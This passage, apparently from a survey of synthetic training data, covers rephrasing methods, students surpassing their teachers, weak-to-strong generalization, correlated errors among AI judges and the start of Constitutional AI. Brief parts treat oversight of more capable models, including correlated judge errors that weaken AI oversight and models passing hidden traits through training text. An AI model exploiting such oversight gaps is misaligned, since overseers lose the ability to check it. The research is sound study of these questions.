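| Llama 3 8B trained on the EntiGraph text | Retrieved passages | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 | The whole document | 86.1% |

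Training on the books themselves lowered the score, even though they contain the answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on such a narrow collection damaged the model's general English, and that the facts appeared in too few forms for it to learn them. Training on the EntiGraph text gave 80% of the improvement that Llama got from looking up passages.

Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of points. For comparison, the team had GPT-4 paraphrase the books repeatedly with three fixed prompts. Accuracy improved more slowly with this text, and the team stopped at 38 million tokens.

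### Why the gains must level off

Yang and colleagues explain the shape of the curve with a toy model. The documents form a network of V entities, and each ordered pair has a direct link with probability p = λ/V, so an entity has about λ links on average. The student knows only the links it has trained on. At each step, the generator picks a random pair (x, y) and looks for a chain of links from x to y. If there is one, the generator writes down a direct link from x to every entity along the chain. After t steps, the share of all pairs that the student knows is about

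p + C·(1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t).

Here C sets the ceiling, a_k is the chance that one step fills in a given pair of type k, and μ(k) is the share of pairs that are of that type. Pairs that lie on many chains fill in faster than remote ones, so growth is linear at first, then roughly logarithmic, and then levels off.

The ceiling depends on how well connected the source is. In a large network, chains of links connect about 88% of entity pairs when there are three links per entity, but only about 34% when there are 1.5. Generating more text cannot exceed this ceiling, because the remaining relations do not follow from the documents.

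The formula fits the measured accuracy closely up to 455 million tokens, but it has enough adjustable parameters that a good fit is only weak evidence for it. The toy student also never infers a relation on its own, which a real model sometimes can. Accuracy was still rising at 455 million tokens, so the experiment does not show how high it could go with these books.

### Rephrasing for a model trained from scratch

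EntiGraph's synthetic text taught the contents of a small document collection to a model already trained on English. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting also helps a model trained from scratch to predict ordinary web text. Their student model had 300 million parameters, and its real training data was 200 million tokens from 164,000 web documents. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrote each document as an encyclopedia-style article up to 32 times. For each amount of synthetic text, the team tuned the number of passes through the real data, the regularisation and the share of synthetic text. They also tuned the student trained only on real text.

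That student reached a loss of 3.55 on unseen web text. With 32 rephrasings per document, the loss fell to 3.41 and appeared to level off. In terms of perplexity, this is a fall from about 35 to 30. To express the gain as an amount of data, Kim and colleagues used a scaling law for real text, loss = 1.89 + 1.30/D^0.23, where D is the amount of text. Solving for D at both losses and dividing gives

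((3.55 − 1.89)/(3.41 − 1.89))^(1/0.23) ≈ 1.47,

which matches their figure of 1.48 apart from rounding. The student did as well as one with 48% more real text, or about 96 million extra tokens. The 32 rephrasings add up to about 3.7 billion tokens, so it took nearly 40 synthetic tokens to replace one new real token. That is a reasonable exchange only for a developer who has plenty of computing power and has run out of text.

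The team got more from the same documents by linking the synthetic texts into what they call megadocuments. The first version joins all the rephrasings of a page and puts the original at the end, whereas ordinary training would scatter them among unrelated texts. This raised the gain to 1.64 times the data. In the second version, a program cuts the page into pieces, and the generator writes the reasoning and background that lead from each piece to the next. This raised the gain to 1.80 times, with a loss of about 3.34.

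The advantage of megadocuments grew with the number of rephrasings. Kim and colleagues attribute this growth to longer training, since the student could train on the linked text for five times as many steps before it began to overfit. With the best settings for plain rephrasing, linking still helped, but by the same amount regardless of the number of rephrasings. Putting the original page at the end of the megadocument worked better than putting it at the beginning. They suspect that the student learns more from predicting a detailed page from vaguer versions of it than from the reverse, as with the position-first chess data of Finzi and colleagues.

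### How much of the gain is distillation?

Llama 3.1 8B had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the student's 200 million. Its rewrites can therefore include facts and phrasing missing from the 164,000 documents, and the student can learn these along with the documents' contents. The best method prompts the model for "any missing background knowledge".

Kim and colleagues offer several reasons to think distillation is not the whole explanation. One is that a student with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the same texts, gained more than the small one, by at least 0.06 in loss. They argue that a stronger student should have gained less if the gain came only from the gap between student and generator. This argument is weak, because the larger student had also seen only 200 million real tokens and was still far behind the generator. It may have gained more because a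 larger student can absorb more of what the generator knows.

They also trained many students separately and averaged their predictions. As the number of students grows, the loss approaches 3.31 for students trained only on real data and 3.32 for students also trained on the output of an earlier model of the same kind (self-distillation). Rephrasing lowered this limit by at least 0.12, so it must do something that averaging and self-distillation do not. However, knowledge from an outside generator would also lower the limit.

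Better evidence comes from an earlier experiment by Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), which Kim and colleagues describe. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrote the same collection of books that EntiGraph used, then trained on 840 million tokens of its rewrites. Accuracy improved by 16.6%, compared with at most 3.5% from training repeatedly on the original books. The same model generated the rewrites and learned from them, so no stronger model supplied the answers. The result also suggests that paraphrasing did badly in the EntiGraph study partly because the team stopped generating paraphrases so early.

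In the same experiment, rewrites by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model did not help and sometimes did harm. A generator needs some skill at rewriting, which it learns from other text. With EntiGraph, the student scored 56.2%, above the 51.3% that GPT-4 scored without the books. This result, like the larger model's self-improvement, is evidence that the source documents contribute to the gain, since GPT-4's prior knowledge of the books cannot be its only source.

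Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, did without a stronger generator. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Train a 3-billion-parameter model on a fixed collection of documents.
2. Find pairs of related documents in the collection, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. Continue training the model to write the second document d₂ when given the first, d₁.
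3. Have this model write new documents from randomly chosen real ones, and train a fresh model on the real and synthetic documents together.

Ordinary pretraining treats documents as independent and so neglects what related ones have in common. Yang and colleagues suggest that the second step teaches the model to infer a shared concept c from one document and to write another document about it:

P(d₂|d₁) = Σ_c P(d₂|c)·P(c|d₁).

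The smaller experiment used 10 billion tokens of real text, and each final model trained on 200 billion tokens in total. Repeating the real text 20 times gave an average accuracy of 47.7% on six sets of questions. Replacing some of the repetition with 75 billion synthetic tokens raised this to 50.0%. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of real text without repetition reached 53.2%, so the synthetic text gave 42% of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much real data.

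With 50 billion real tokens and a trillion tokens in total, the synthetic text delivered 48% of the benefit. But accuracy rose by only 0.8 points, and the comparison model had 482 billion different tokens, less than ten times the 50 billion.

Since the synthetic text came from a model trained on the same collection, this experiment separates rewriting from distillation better than any of the others. It shows that repeated training on a collection leaves some of its useful information unlearned. However, the comparison matches only the number of tokens in the final training run. It does not count the additional computation used to pair documents, train the generator and write 75 billion tokens. *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation, presents the two methods as complementary, with EntiGraph for learning a small specialised collection and bootstrapping for getting more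 out of a large general one.

### Rephrased pages and generated textbooks

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote three kinds of text: web pages rewritten in clear encyclopedic prose, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages. The researchers evaluated each trained model by its loss on a varied set of English texts.

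Student models trained only on rephrased pages learned no faster than those trained on ordinary web text, and those trained only on textbooks did notably worse. Mixing the synthetic text with web text worked better. With one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds web text, students reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone at large data budgets. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text converged near 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% for small models and small budgets, and it rose with scale.

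The amount of outside information may explain part of the difference. A rephrased page takes most of its facts from a whole source document, whereas a textbook chapter starts from a few keywords or an outline, and the generator supplies nearly everything else from its parameters.

*Strong Model Collapse* claims that even a small fixed share of synthetic data eventually stops progress. But when Kang and colleagues extended their fitted curves to unlimited data and model size, every mixture ended with a lower loss than web text alone. This result is an extrapolation from a single round of training. The web text was also unfiltered, so some of the benefit may come from cleaning it up. The textbook results did resemble the predictions of collapse theory, especially at small data budgets.

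### Prompts, generator size and uniform style

*Demystifying Synthetic Data* also found that rephrasings by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were better training data than those by a 3-billion-parameter one, but that rephrasings by a 70-billion-parameter model were no better than the 8-billion-parameter model's and sometimes worse.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found an even lower threshold. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter students on 21 billion tokens each, usually half synthetic and half original. The original half came from FineWeb-HQ, a selection of educational web pages, and the 1-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 rewrote those pages to make the synthetic half. The table shows average scores on 12 benchmarks. DCLM, another filtered web collection, was the best of the ordinary datasets they tested.

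| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-HQ alone | 11.8 |
| DCLM alone | 13.8 |
| FineWeb-HQ plus encyclopedia-style paraphrases | 13.1 |
| FineWeb-HQ plus tutorials | 14.3 |
| FineWeb-HQ plus lists of frequent questions | 14.5 |
| FineWeb-HQ plus varied question–answer pairs | 14.6 |
| FineWeb-HQ plus tables with a question | 14.8 |
| FineWeb-HQ plus mathematical word problems | 15.3 |

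The prompt mattered more than the size of the generator. With the word-problem prompt, a 270-million-parameter Gemma gave a score of 13.8, the 1-billion version 15.3 and the 27-billion version 14.8. The pattern was similar for larger students. A more complicated prompt, in which the generator plans before rewriting, did benefit from a 4-billion-parameter model.

*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, reports that its rewritten data beat Nemotron-Synth, an earlier synthetic collection, by 2.0 to 3.1 points when used to train students of 1 to 8 billion parameters. *It's All Training* (2026) cites it as evidence that returns diminish once the generator exceeds about 3 billion parameters. The three studies place the threshold anywhere from 1 to 8 billion, depending on the prompts and tests, and none found a need for the largest generators. If the gains came mainly from the generator's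 knowledge of facts, models that know more should have written better training data. But even a small generator has usually been trained on far more text than a student given 21 billion tokens.

A model that follows instructions too uniformly can produce poor training data. Niklaus and colleagues compared word problems from two generators with 1.7 billion parameters, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, using 1,000 outputs from each. All of Qwen's outputs contained a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. Of Qwen's outputs, 115 began with the same words, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Niklaus and colleagues call this uniformity "template collapse" and attribute the weaker performance to it. SmolLM2's fine-tuning had also included rewriting tasks, so uniformity may not be the only cause.

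Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens. Student models trained on its tables scored 17.2 on average. Such formats helped most with reading comprehension and factual questions, but on two tests of everyday reasoning the students did worse than those trained on DCLM. The researchers warn that part of the improvement may come from synthetic text that looks like the benchmarks. Adding original web text restored some of the lost ability, which helps explain why mixtures beat synthetic text alone with all four of their own formats.

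Rewriting can also make poor sources useful. Students scored 13.0 when half their training text was FineWeb-HQ and the other half was tutorials rewritten from pages with little educational value. Students trained only on FineWeb-HQ scored 11.8, and those trained only on the poor pages in their original form scored 8.8.

### SYNTH: 80 billion tokens from 58,698 articles

*It's All Training*, by a team from the French company PleIAs and several universities, goes further and trains models on synthetic text alone. The team's SYNTH dataset contains almost 80 billion tokens. It draws mainly on 58,698 Wikipedia articles, plus a few thousand pages of recipes and practical advice.

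One helper model reads a passage and writes a question under randomly chosen constraints, such as question type, difficulty, language and kind of user. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, because a student model trained only on confident answers would learn to answer everything. A program then finds the passage most closely related to the original, and a second helper model uses both to write reasoning and an answer. Other pipelines produce arithmetic, editing tasks, multiple-choice questions and creative writing.

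The team trained three 600-million-parameter models of the same design, one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia repeated about 17 times, and one on 130 billion tokens of educational PDF files. The Wikipedia and PDF models could not produce valid multiple-choice answers, so the team fine-tuned them on conversations and exam questions. The SYNTH model still led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tasks and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. Removing the reasoning from SYNTH while keeping the questions and answers barely changed multiple-choice accuracy but lowered open-ended accuracy from 24.3% to 22.0%.

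The comparison with repeated Wikipedia is close to a direct test of whether restating text works better than repeating it, but two differences besides restating could explain part of the gap. SYNTH gives a model far more practice at answering questions than a short round of fine-tuning does. Both helper models were also trained for their task on the output of a much stronger model, so SYNTH passes on some of that model's skill at reasoning and answering.

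Niklaus and colleagues got the opposite ranking when they tested SYNTH's 2025 release, which scored 10.0 to DCLM's 13.8. Their student models were trained on 21 billion tokens, while the 600-million-parameter SYNTH model was trained on 158 billion. They also tested models by having them complete text after three examples, which suits models trained on ordinary web text. Differences in the tests may therefore explain much of the disagreement.

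SYNTH's narrow coverage is easier to see. The team asked its largest model, which has 13 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token, about various Wikipedia subjects. On subjects from the source articles, it declined to answer 20% of the time, and 82% of its checkable claims were right. On other subjects, it declined 67% of the time, and 62% of its claims were right. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token, declined 7% of the time on those other subjects, and 81% of its claims were right. SYNTH models also did badly on benchmarks where broad knowledge of the web helps, such as the science questions of ARC-Challenge.

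A narrow source matters less when a developer wants a specialized model. The same team expanded about 93 million tokens of telecommunications text to 460 million. Fine-tuning on this text raised the 600-million-parameter model's accuracy on a set of telecommunications questions from 41.6% to 56.7%.

### Invented facts

A generator can also add claims that its source does not support. In the bootstrapping experiments, Yang and colleagues used automated fact-checking and found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents from the smaller run and 8.7% from the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. In one case, the real page was a complaint that the staff of a San Diego café could not make a good espresso, but the synthetic page written from it described the café's baristas as amazing.

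Students trained on this text still improved on average, but general benchmarks may not test the facts that the generator got wrong. For EntiGraph, Yang and colleagues checked some of the synthetic text for a few books by hand and found no errors. They attribute this to GPT-4's strength and warn that harder material, such as a complex research paper, could lead to more fabrication. A developer who chooses a small generator to save money should check its accuracy separately, because a lower average loss does not show that the generated text is true.

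### The last 10% of human data

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) measured the effect of replacing human examples with synthetic ones in eight datasets for fact verification and question answering, where each example refers to a source text. They had GPT-3.5 write new examples from the same texts, then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on sets of constant size with different shares of synthetic examples.

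Replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones reduced accuracy only slightly. Replacing the last 10% caused a much larger drop on every dataset. With training sets of 5,000 examples, a model trained on a set that included 125 human examples reliably did better than one trained on a set with none. On one dataset, adding 200 human examples to a synthetic set helped as much as adding more than 17,000 synthetic ones.

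Both kinds of example drew on the same source texts, so the advantage of the human examples must come from how people used those texts. GPT-3.5 wrote longer questions and stayed closer to the source's wording than people did, and people asked about the beginning of the text much more often. People also wrote the test examples, which came from the same datasets as the human training examples. Those 125 examples may therefore have helped partly by showing the student what the test questions look like. Ashok and May leave open whether they would help as much with human-written questions from elsewhere.

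## Students that outperform the models or people they learned from

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show that a student trained only to imitate can sometimes score higher on a task than every person or model that produced its training data. They call this transcendence. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways it can happen. A student can average out its sources' independent errors, take each answer from whichever source knows the subject, or combine pieces of knowledge that no single source has all of.

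The information limit allows all three, because it caps the student at the combined information in its sources, which can be far more than any one of them contains.

### Three players and a low sampling temperature

Suppose three chess players face the same three positions, and each finds the best move in two and blunders in the other. A student that imitates them perfectly gives each move the average of the players' probabilities. Its expected score is the average of their scores, so it can't beat the best player. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any number of experts who contribute equally to every kind of input.

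A lower sampling temperature changes the result. If each player blunders in a different position, the student gives the best move in every position a probability of 2/3 and the blunder 1/3. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales, so the chance of the best move becomes

2^(1/τ) / (2^(1/τ) + 1).

The student's probability of choosing the correct move is 80% at a temperature of 0.5 and 99.9% at 0.1. The student in effect takes a majority vote among the players, and it gets all three positions right although no player did.

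Now suppose all three players always choose the same wrong move in a position. The best move never appears in the data, so no temperature can recover it. If they play the best move 40% of the time and the same wrong move otherwise, a low temperature does harm, as with majority votes among one model's answers. The table gives the chance that the student plays the best move in a single position.

| Temperature | One of the three players blunders | All three always make the same blunder | All three make the same blunder 60% of the time |
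|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0% | 1.7% |

The averaging can also work with a single source. Zhang and colleagues prove that a student can outperform one expert whose only fault is sometimes choosing at random.

### Chess models trained on weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on Lichess games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. The models read the moves and results as plain text, without a board or the rules. The team estimated each model's rating from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish.

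At a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the most probable text, the models with caps of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a level of about 1,500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. The model with the lower cap gained about 500 Elo points over its cap, a lead that corresponds to winning more than nine games in ten.

The researchers traced the gain by taking positions from 100 of that model's games against the weakest Stockfish level and comparing the moves the model would choose at different temperatures.

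| Temperature | Average chance of winning, as Stockfish estimates it | Moves that match Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The gain averaged only about 2 points per move but exceeded 5 in some positions. Low temperature helped mostly by preventing occasional bad mistakes.

The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass that rating. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the data. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players' choices varied less as the rating cap rose. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated player who does the same. This is plausible, but the two models that surpassed their caps also stopped at about 1,500. A small network that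 isn't given the board position may have trouble playing above that level, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find ideas that human experts cannot.

### Choosing and combining expertise

Abreu and colleagues tested all three routes with a network of facts about fictional people and places. They trained a language model on paragraphs written by simulated experts, each of whom knew part of the network.

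In the test of averaging, 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. GPT-2, trained on their paragraphs, answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding, but scored close to the experts' 20% at a temperature of 1. The correct answer could win with a fifth of the votes because the wrong answers were scattered, as in other open-ended votes.

Real non-experts often share the same misconceptions, so averaging their answers may fail. A student can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If each writes half the text on each subject, an imitator sampled at a temperature of 1 also scores 60%. If each instead writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the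 imitator scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% at the same temperature.

For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the student can surpass both only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0.

Here r_a(x) is how well expert a does on question x, and g(a|x) is the chance that text about x comes from a. In words, the expert who does better on a subject must also tend to write more about it. Each expert in the experiments knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model learned nearly all of them when there were enough experts who wrote mostly about their own subjects.

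The hardest test used questions that needed two facts from different experts. For example, one expert might know who directed a film and another where that director was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the single facts, which it learned almost perfectly, and on 80,000 two-step facts, each within one expert's field. The model then answered 34% of the questions that crossed fields, compared with 20% for a method that guessed based on which names appeared together. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples. A student succeeds only if it sees enough combinations to make learning the general rule simpler than memorising each case.

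Letting the model write down the intermediate fact before answering raised accuracy above 60%. Each step then only requires it to recall a fact that some expert had supplied.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

In these experiments, the student learned everything it knew about the invented world from the experts. But a pretrained student may already know more about a task than the model that labels its training data. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied this case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a stand-in for the future problem of people having to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Their experiment had three steps.

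1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 80%, the student has closed 50% of the gap between the supervisor and the copy. The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed greatly in size.

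| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of extra techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language-classification questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | From 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 for the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs closer in size | Training a chain of ever larger models helped |
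| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | 30–40%, but only by using correct labels to decide when to stop |

The technique that worked well on language questions rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. The last task, reward modelling, is the most relevant to alignment because developers use reward models' predictions to train chatbots. It also had the weakest results, and Burns and colleagues could not explain why.

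A student that fitted unlimited weak labels exactly would copy all of the supervisor's mistakes and recover none of the gap. In the experiments, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once, a sign of this copying. Yet larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones.

Burns and colleagues warn that the set-up may be too favourable. A future model trained on human text could be so good at predicting human mistakes that it learns to copy them. The students had probably also read human-level answers to similar questions during pretraining, whereas abilities beyond the human level may be harder to bring out.

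### Why a student can reject its teacher's errors

One theoretical explanation is that the student cannot fit all of the supervisor's mistakes. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) develops this idea for regression, where under suitable assumptions

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them.

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between them, where all three are average squared differences. This holds if the set of functions the student can represent is convex (it contains every average of its members) and includes the truth, and the student chooses the member closest to the supervisor's labels. The truth, the student and the supervisor then form a triangle with an angle of at least 90° at the student, so the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem. For example, if the supervisor's error is 10 and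 the disagreement is 4, the student's error is at most 6. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) removes the convexity assumption, but the gain then depends on a remaining error term being small.

Later theories examine how much the student gains. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that in one class of simple networks, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. Cutting the teacher's error tenfold would cut the student's a hundredfold. For other targets and training lengths, the gain is smaller or absent. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) emphasises that a poor supervisor or too much training on its labels limits the student.

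*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested which pairs of supervisor and student language models produce the largest gains for the student. The researchers paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their original answers differed more from the supervisor's (r = −0.85 between similarity and gain). The correlation was much weaker (−0.35) after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

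Goel and colleagues also looked for the source of the gain by comparing each student with a copy trained on correct labels. Where the supervisor was wrong and this copy was right, the student answered correctly 71.9% of the time, so it was drawing on its own knowledge. Where the supervisor was right and the copy was wrong, the student was correct 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. But some of these correct answers could be luck, since the tasks have only two possible answers and two training runs of one model seldom agree on every answer.

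Recent work has greatly improved on the 2023 results for human preferences, at least with small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents search for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from a half-billion-parameter one. The agents recovered 97% of the gap within five days, whereas two of the human researchers had recovered at most 23% after seven days of tuning earlier methods.

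One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, uses Bayes' rule to combine the weak label with the student's own opinion. Suppose the student thinks answer A is better with probability 80%, while the weak label favours B and such labels are right 60% of the time. The corrected probability of A is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%,

so the method overrules the label. If the student had started at 52%, the result would be 42% and the label would win. A student with no clear opinion can't correct its supervisor. Wen and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The base model's preferences were too weak, and the improvement of 0.5 points was within the noise.

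The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The scores revealed some information about the correct labels, so the weak supervisor was not the only outside source of information. Still, the best method also worked on mathematics and code, which the agents had not used to develop it. *Trust Functions* (2026) explicitly uses correct labels to train a small network that predicts which of the weak teacher's labels to trust.

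### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

A student can also improve by training on answers worse than its own if it learns how those answers differ from each other. Geng, Ivison and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) using DPO, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer.

In their simplest test, the researchers counted the bold section headings in a model's answers. A small Llama model wrote 5.9 per answer on average. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. But when the researchers used DPO to make the model prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81.1. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged from 5.9. The model learned from the pairs whether to write more or fewer headings, but not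 how many to write.

They then tried the idea on general abilities. The student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. The preferred answer in each pair came from a small model and the rejected one from an even smaller model of the same family. The student's developers had instead used answers from much larger models, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Preferred answers (model's own score) | Rejected answers (model's own score) | Student's score after DPO |
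|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (34.3) | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (55.5) | Llama 3.2 1B (38.7) | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (57.5) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | 63.4 |
| Developers' original data | | 63.0 |

The outside information here is that the larger model usually writes the better answer. Preferring the larger model's answer matched GPT-4o's judgment on 80.5% of pairs, and relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o did not raise the average score. Some of the gain may be ordinary distillation, because a model that is weak on average can still be strong on some tasks. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen, for example, scored 63.1 on MATH, about twice the student's 31.2. But distillation doesn't explain all of the gain, because the Llama pairs raised the student from 76.0 to 81.5 on GSM8K, where the better Llama model scored only 75.7.

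Geng and colleagues prove a version of the result for a simple linear classifier. Each model is a direction in space, and its quality is the cosine of its angle to the true direction: α_0 for the student, α_c for the better teacher and α_r for the worse one. Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers. It helps, if it stops in time, when

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0·s,

where s measures how far the student's own errors point the same way as the difference between the teachers' errors. Take teachers with cosines of 0.5 and 0.3, which classify 67% and 60% of examples correctly, and a student with a cosine of 0.8, which gets 80% right. The pairs help if s is below 0.09. Unrelated directions barely overlap in a space with many dimensions, so this is usually easy to satisfy. Errors that the two teachers share do no harm, because they cancel in the difference.

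Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, a larger difference in quality between the two models gave better results up to about half a point on a five-point scale, and then the benefit levelled off. Training on pairs in which a 72-billion-parameter model's answers were preferred over those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the student worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO taught the student to avoid the rejected answers, which were much better than its own.

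### How independent are different models' errors?

In each of these cases, the student needs either training data whose errors are independent of each other or of the student's own errors, or knowledge of its own that the data bring out. Using many models does not guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from several hundred models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend.

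The correlation between errors, ρ, is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. If n sources have an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so more sources soon stop helping. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five open models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than five. For GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 92% of the time on average, the correlation was 0.56, and the three together were worth 1.4.

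People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people to about 2.1.

Copies of one model do even worse. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between two rough numerical estimates from the same model and 0.59 between estimates from different models. Retraining a model with a different random seed adds little independence. When Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model with different seeds, the second judge was worth 0.11 of an independent one. Copies can also pass hidden traits to each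 other through training text.

The evidence on model families is mixed. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 within families of vision-language models and 0.53 between different families, but Hossain and colleagues found no consistent difference between families, or between providers of the leading models.

When models make the same mistakes, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but a student trained on the majority's answers would have learned the shared mistakes.

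## AI-written feedback in alignment training

Alignment training is meant to make a model helpful, honest and unwilling to cause harm. These qualities have no answer key, so developers first relied on people's opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same procedure, but a language model makes the choices.

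The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x,y). The difference between two scores determines the predicted preference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each answer, and a lead of 1 point means 73%. Reinforcement learning raises the average score, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result is

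π(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β),

which is the sharpening formula with the reward model's score in place of the model's own log-probability.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced RLAIF in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless chatbot without any human labels of harmful answers. They started with a chatbot that RLHF had made helpful, but it also complied with harmful requests.

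1. *Critique and revision.* The chatbot answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful behaviour, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. An instruction then asks it to list what is harmful about its answer, and another asks it to rewrite the answer without those faults. In the wifi example, the first answer recommends an app and the rewritten one advises against the break-in. The chatbot revises its answer to each of 182,831 prompts four times, each time under one of 16 written principles chosen at random.
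2. *Supervised fine-tuning.* A pretrained model trains on the revised answers, mixed with the helpful chatbot's answers to ordinary requests.
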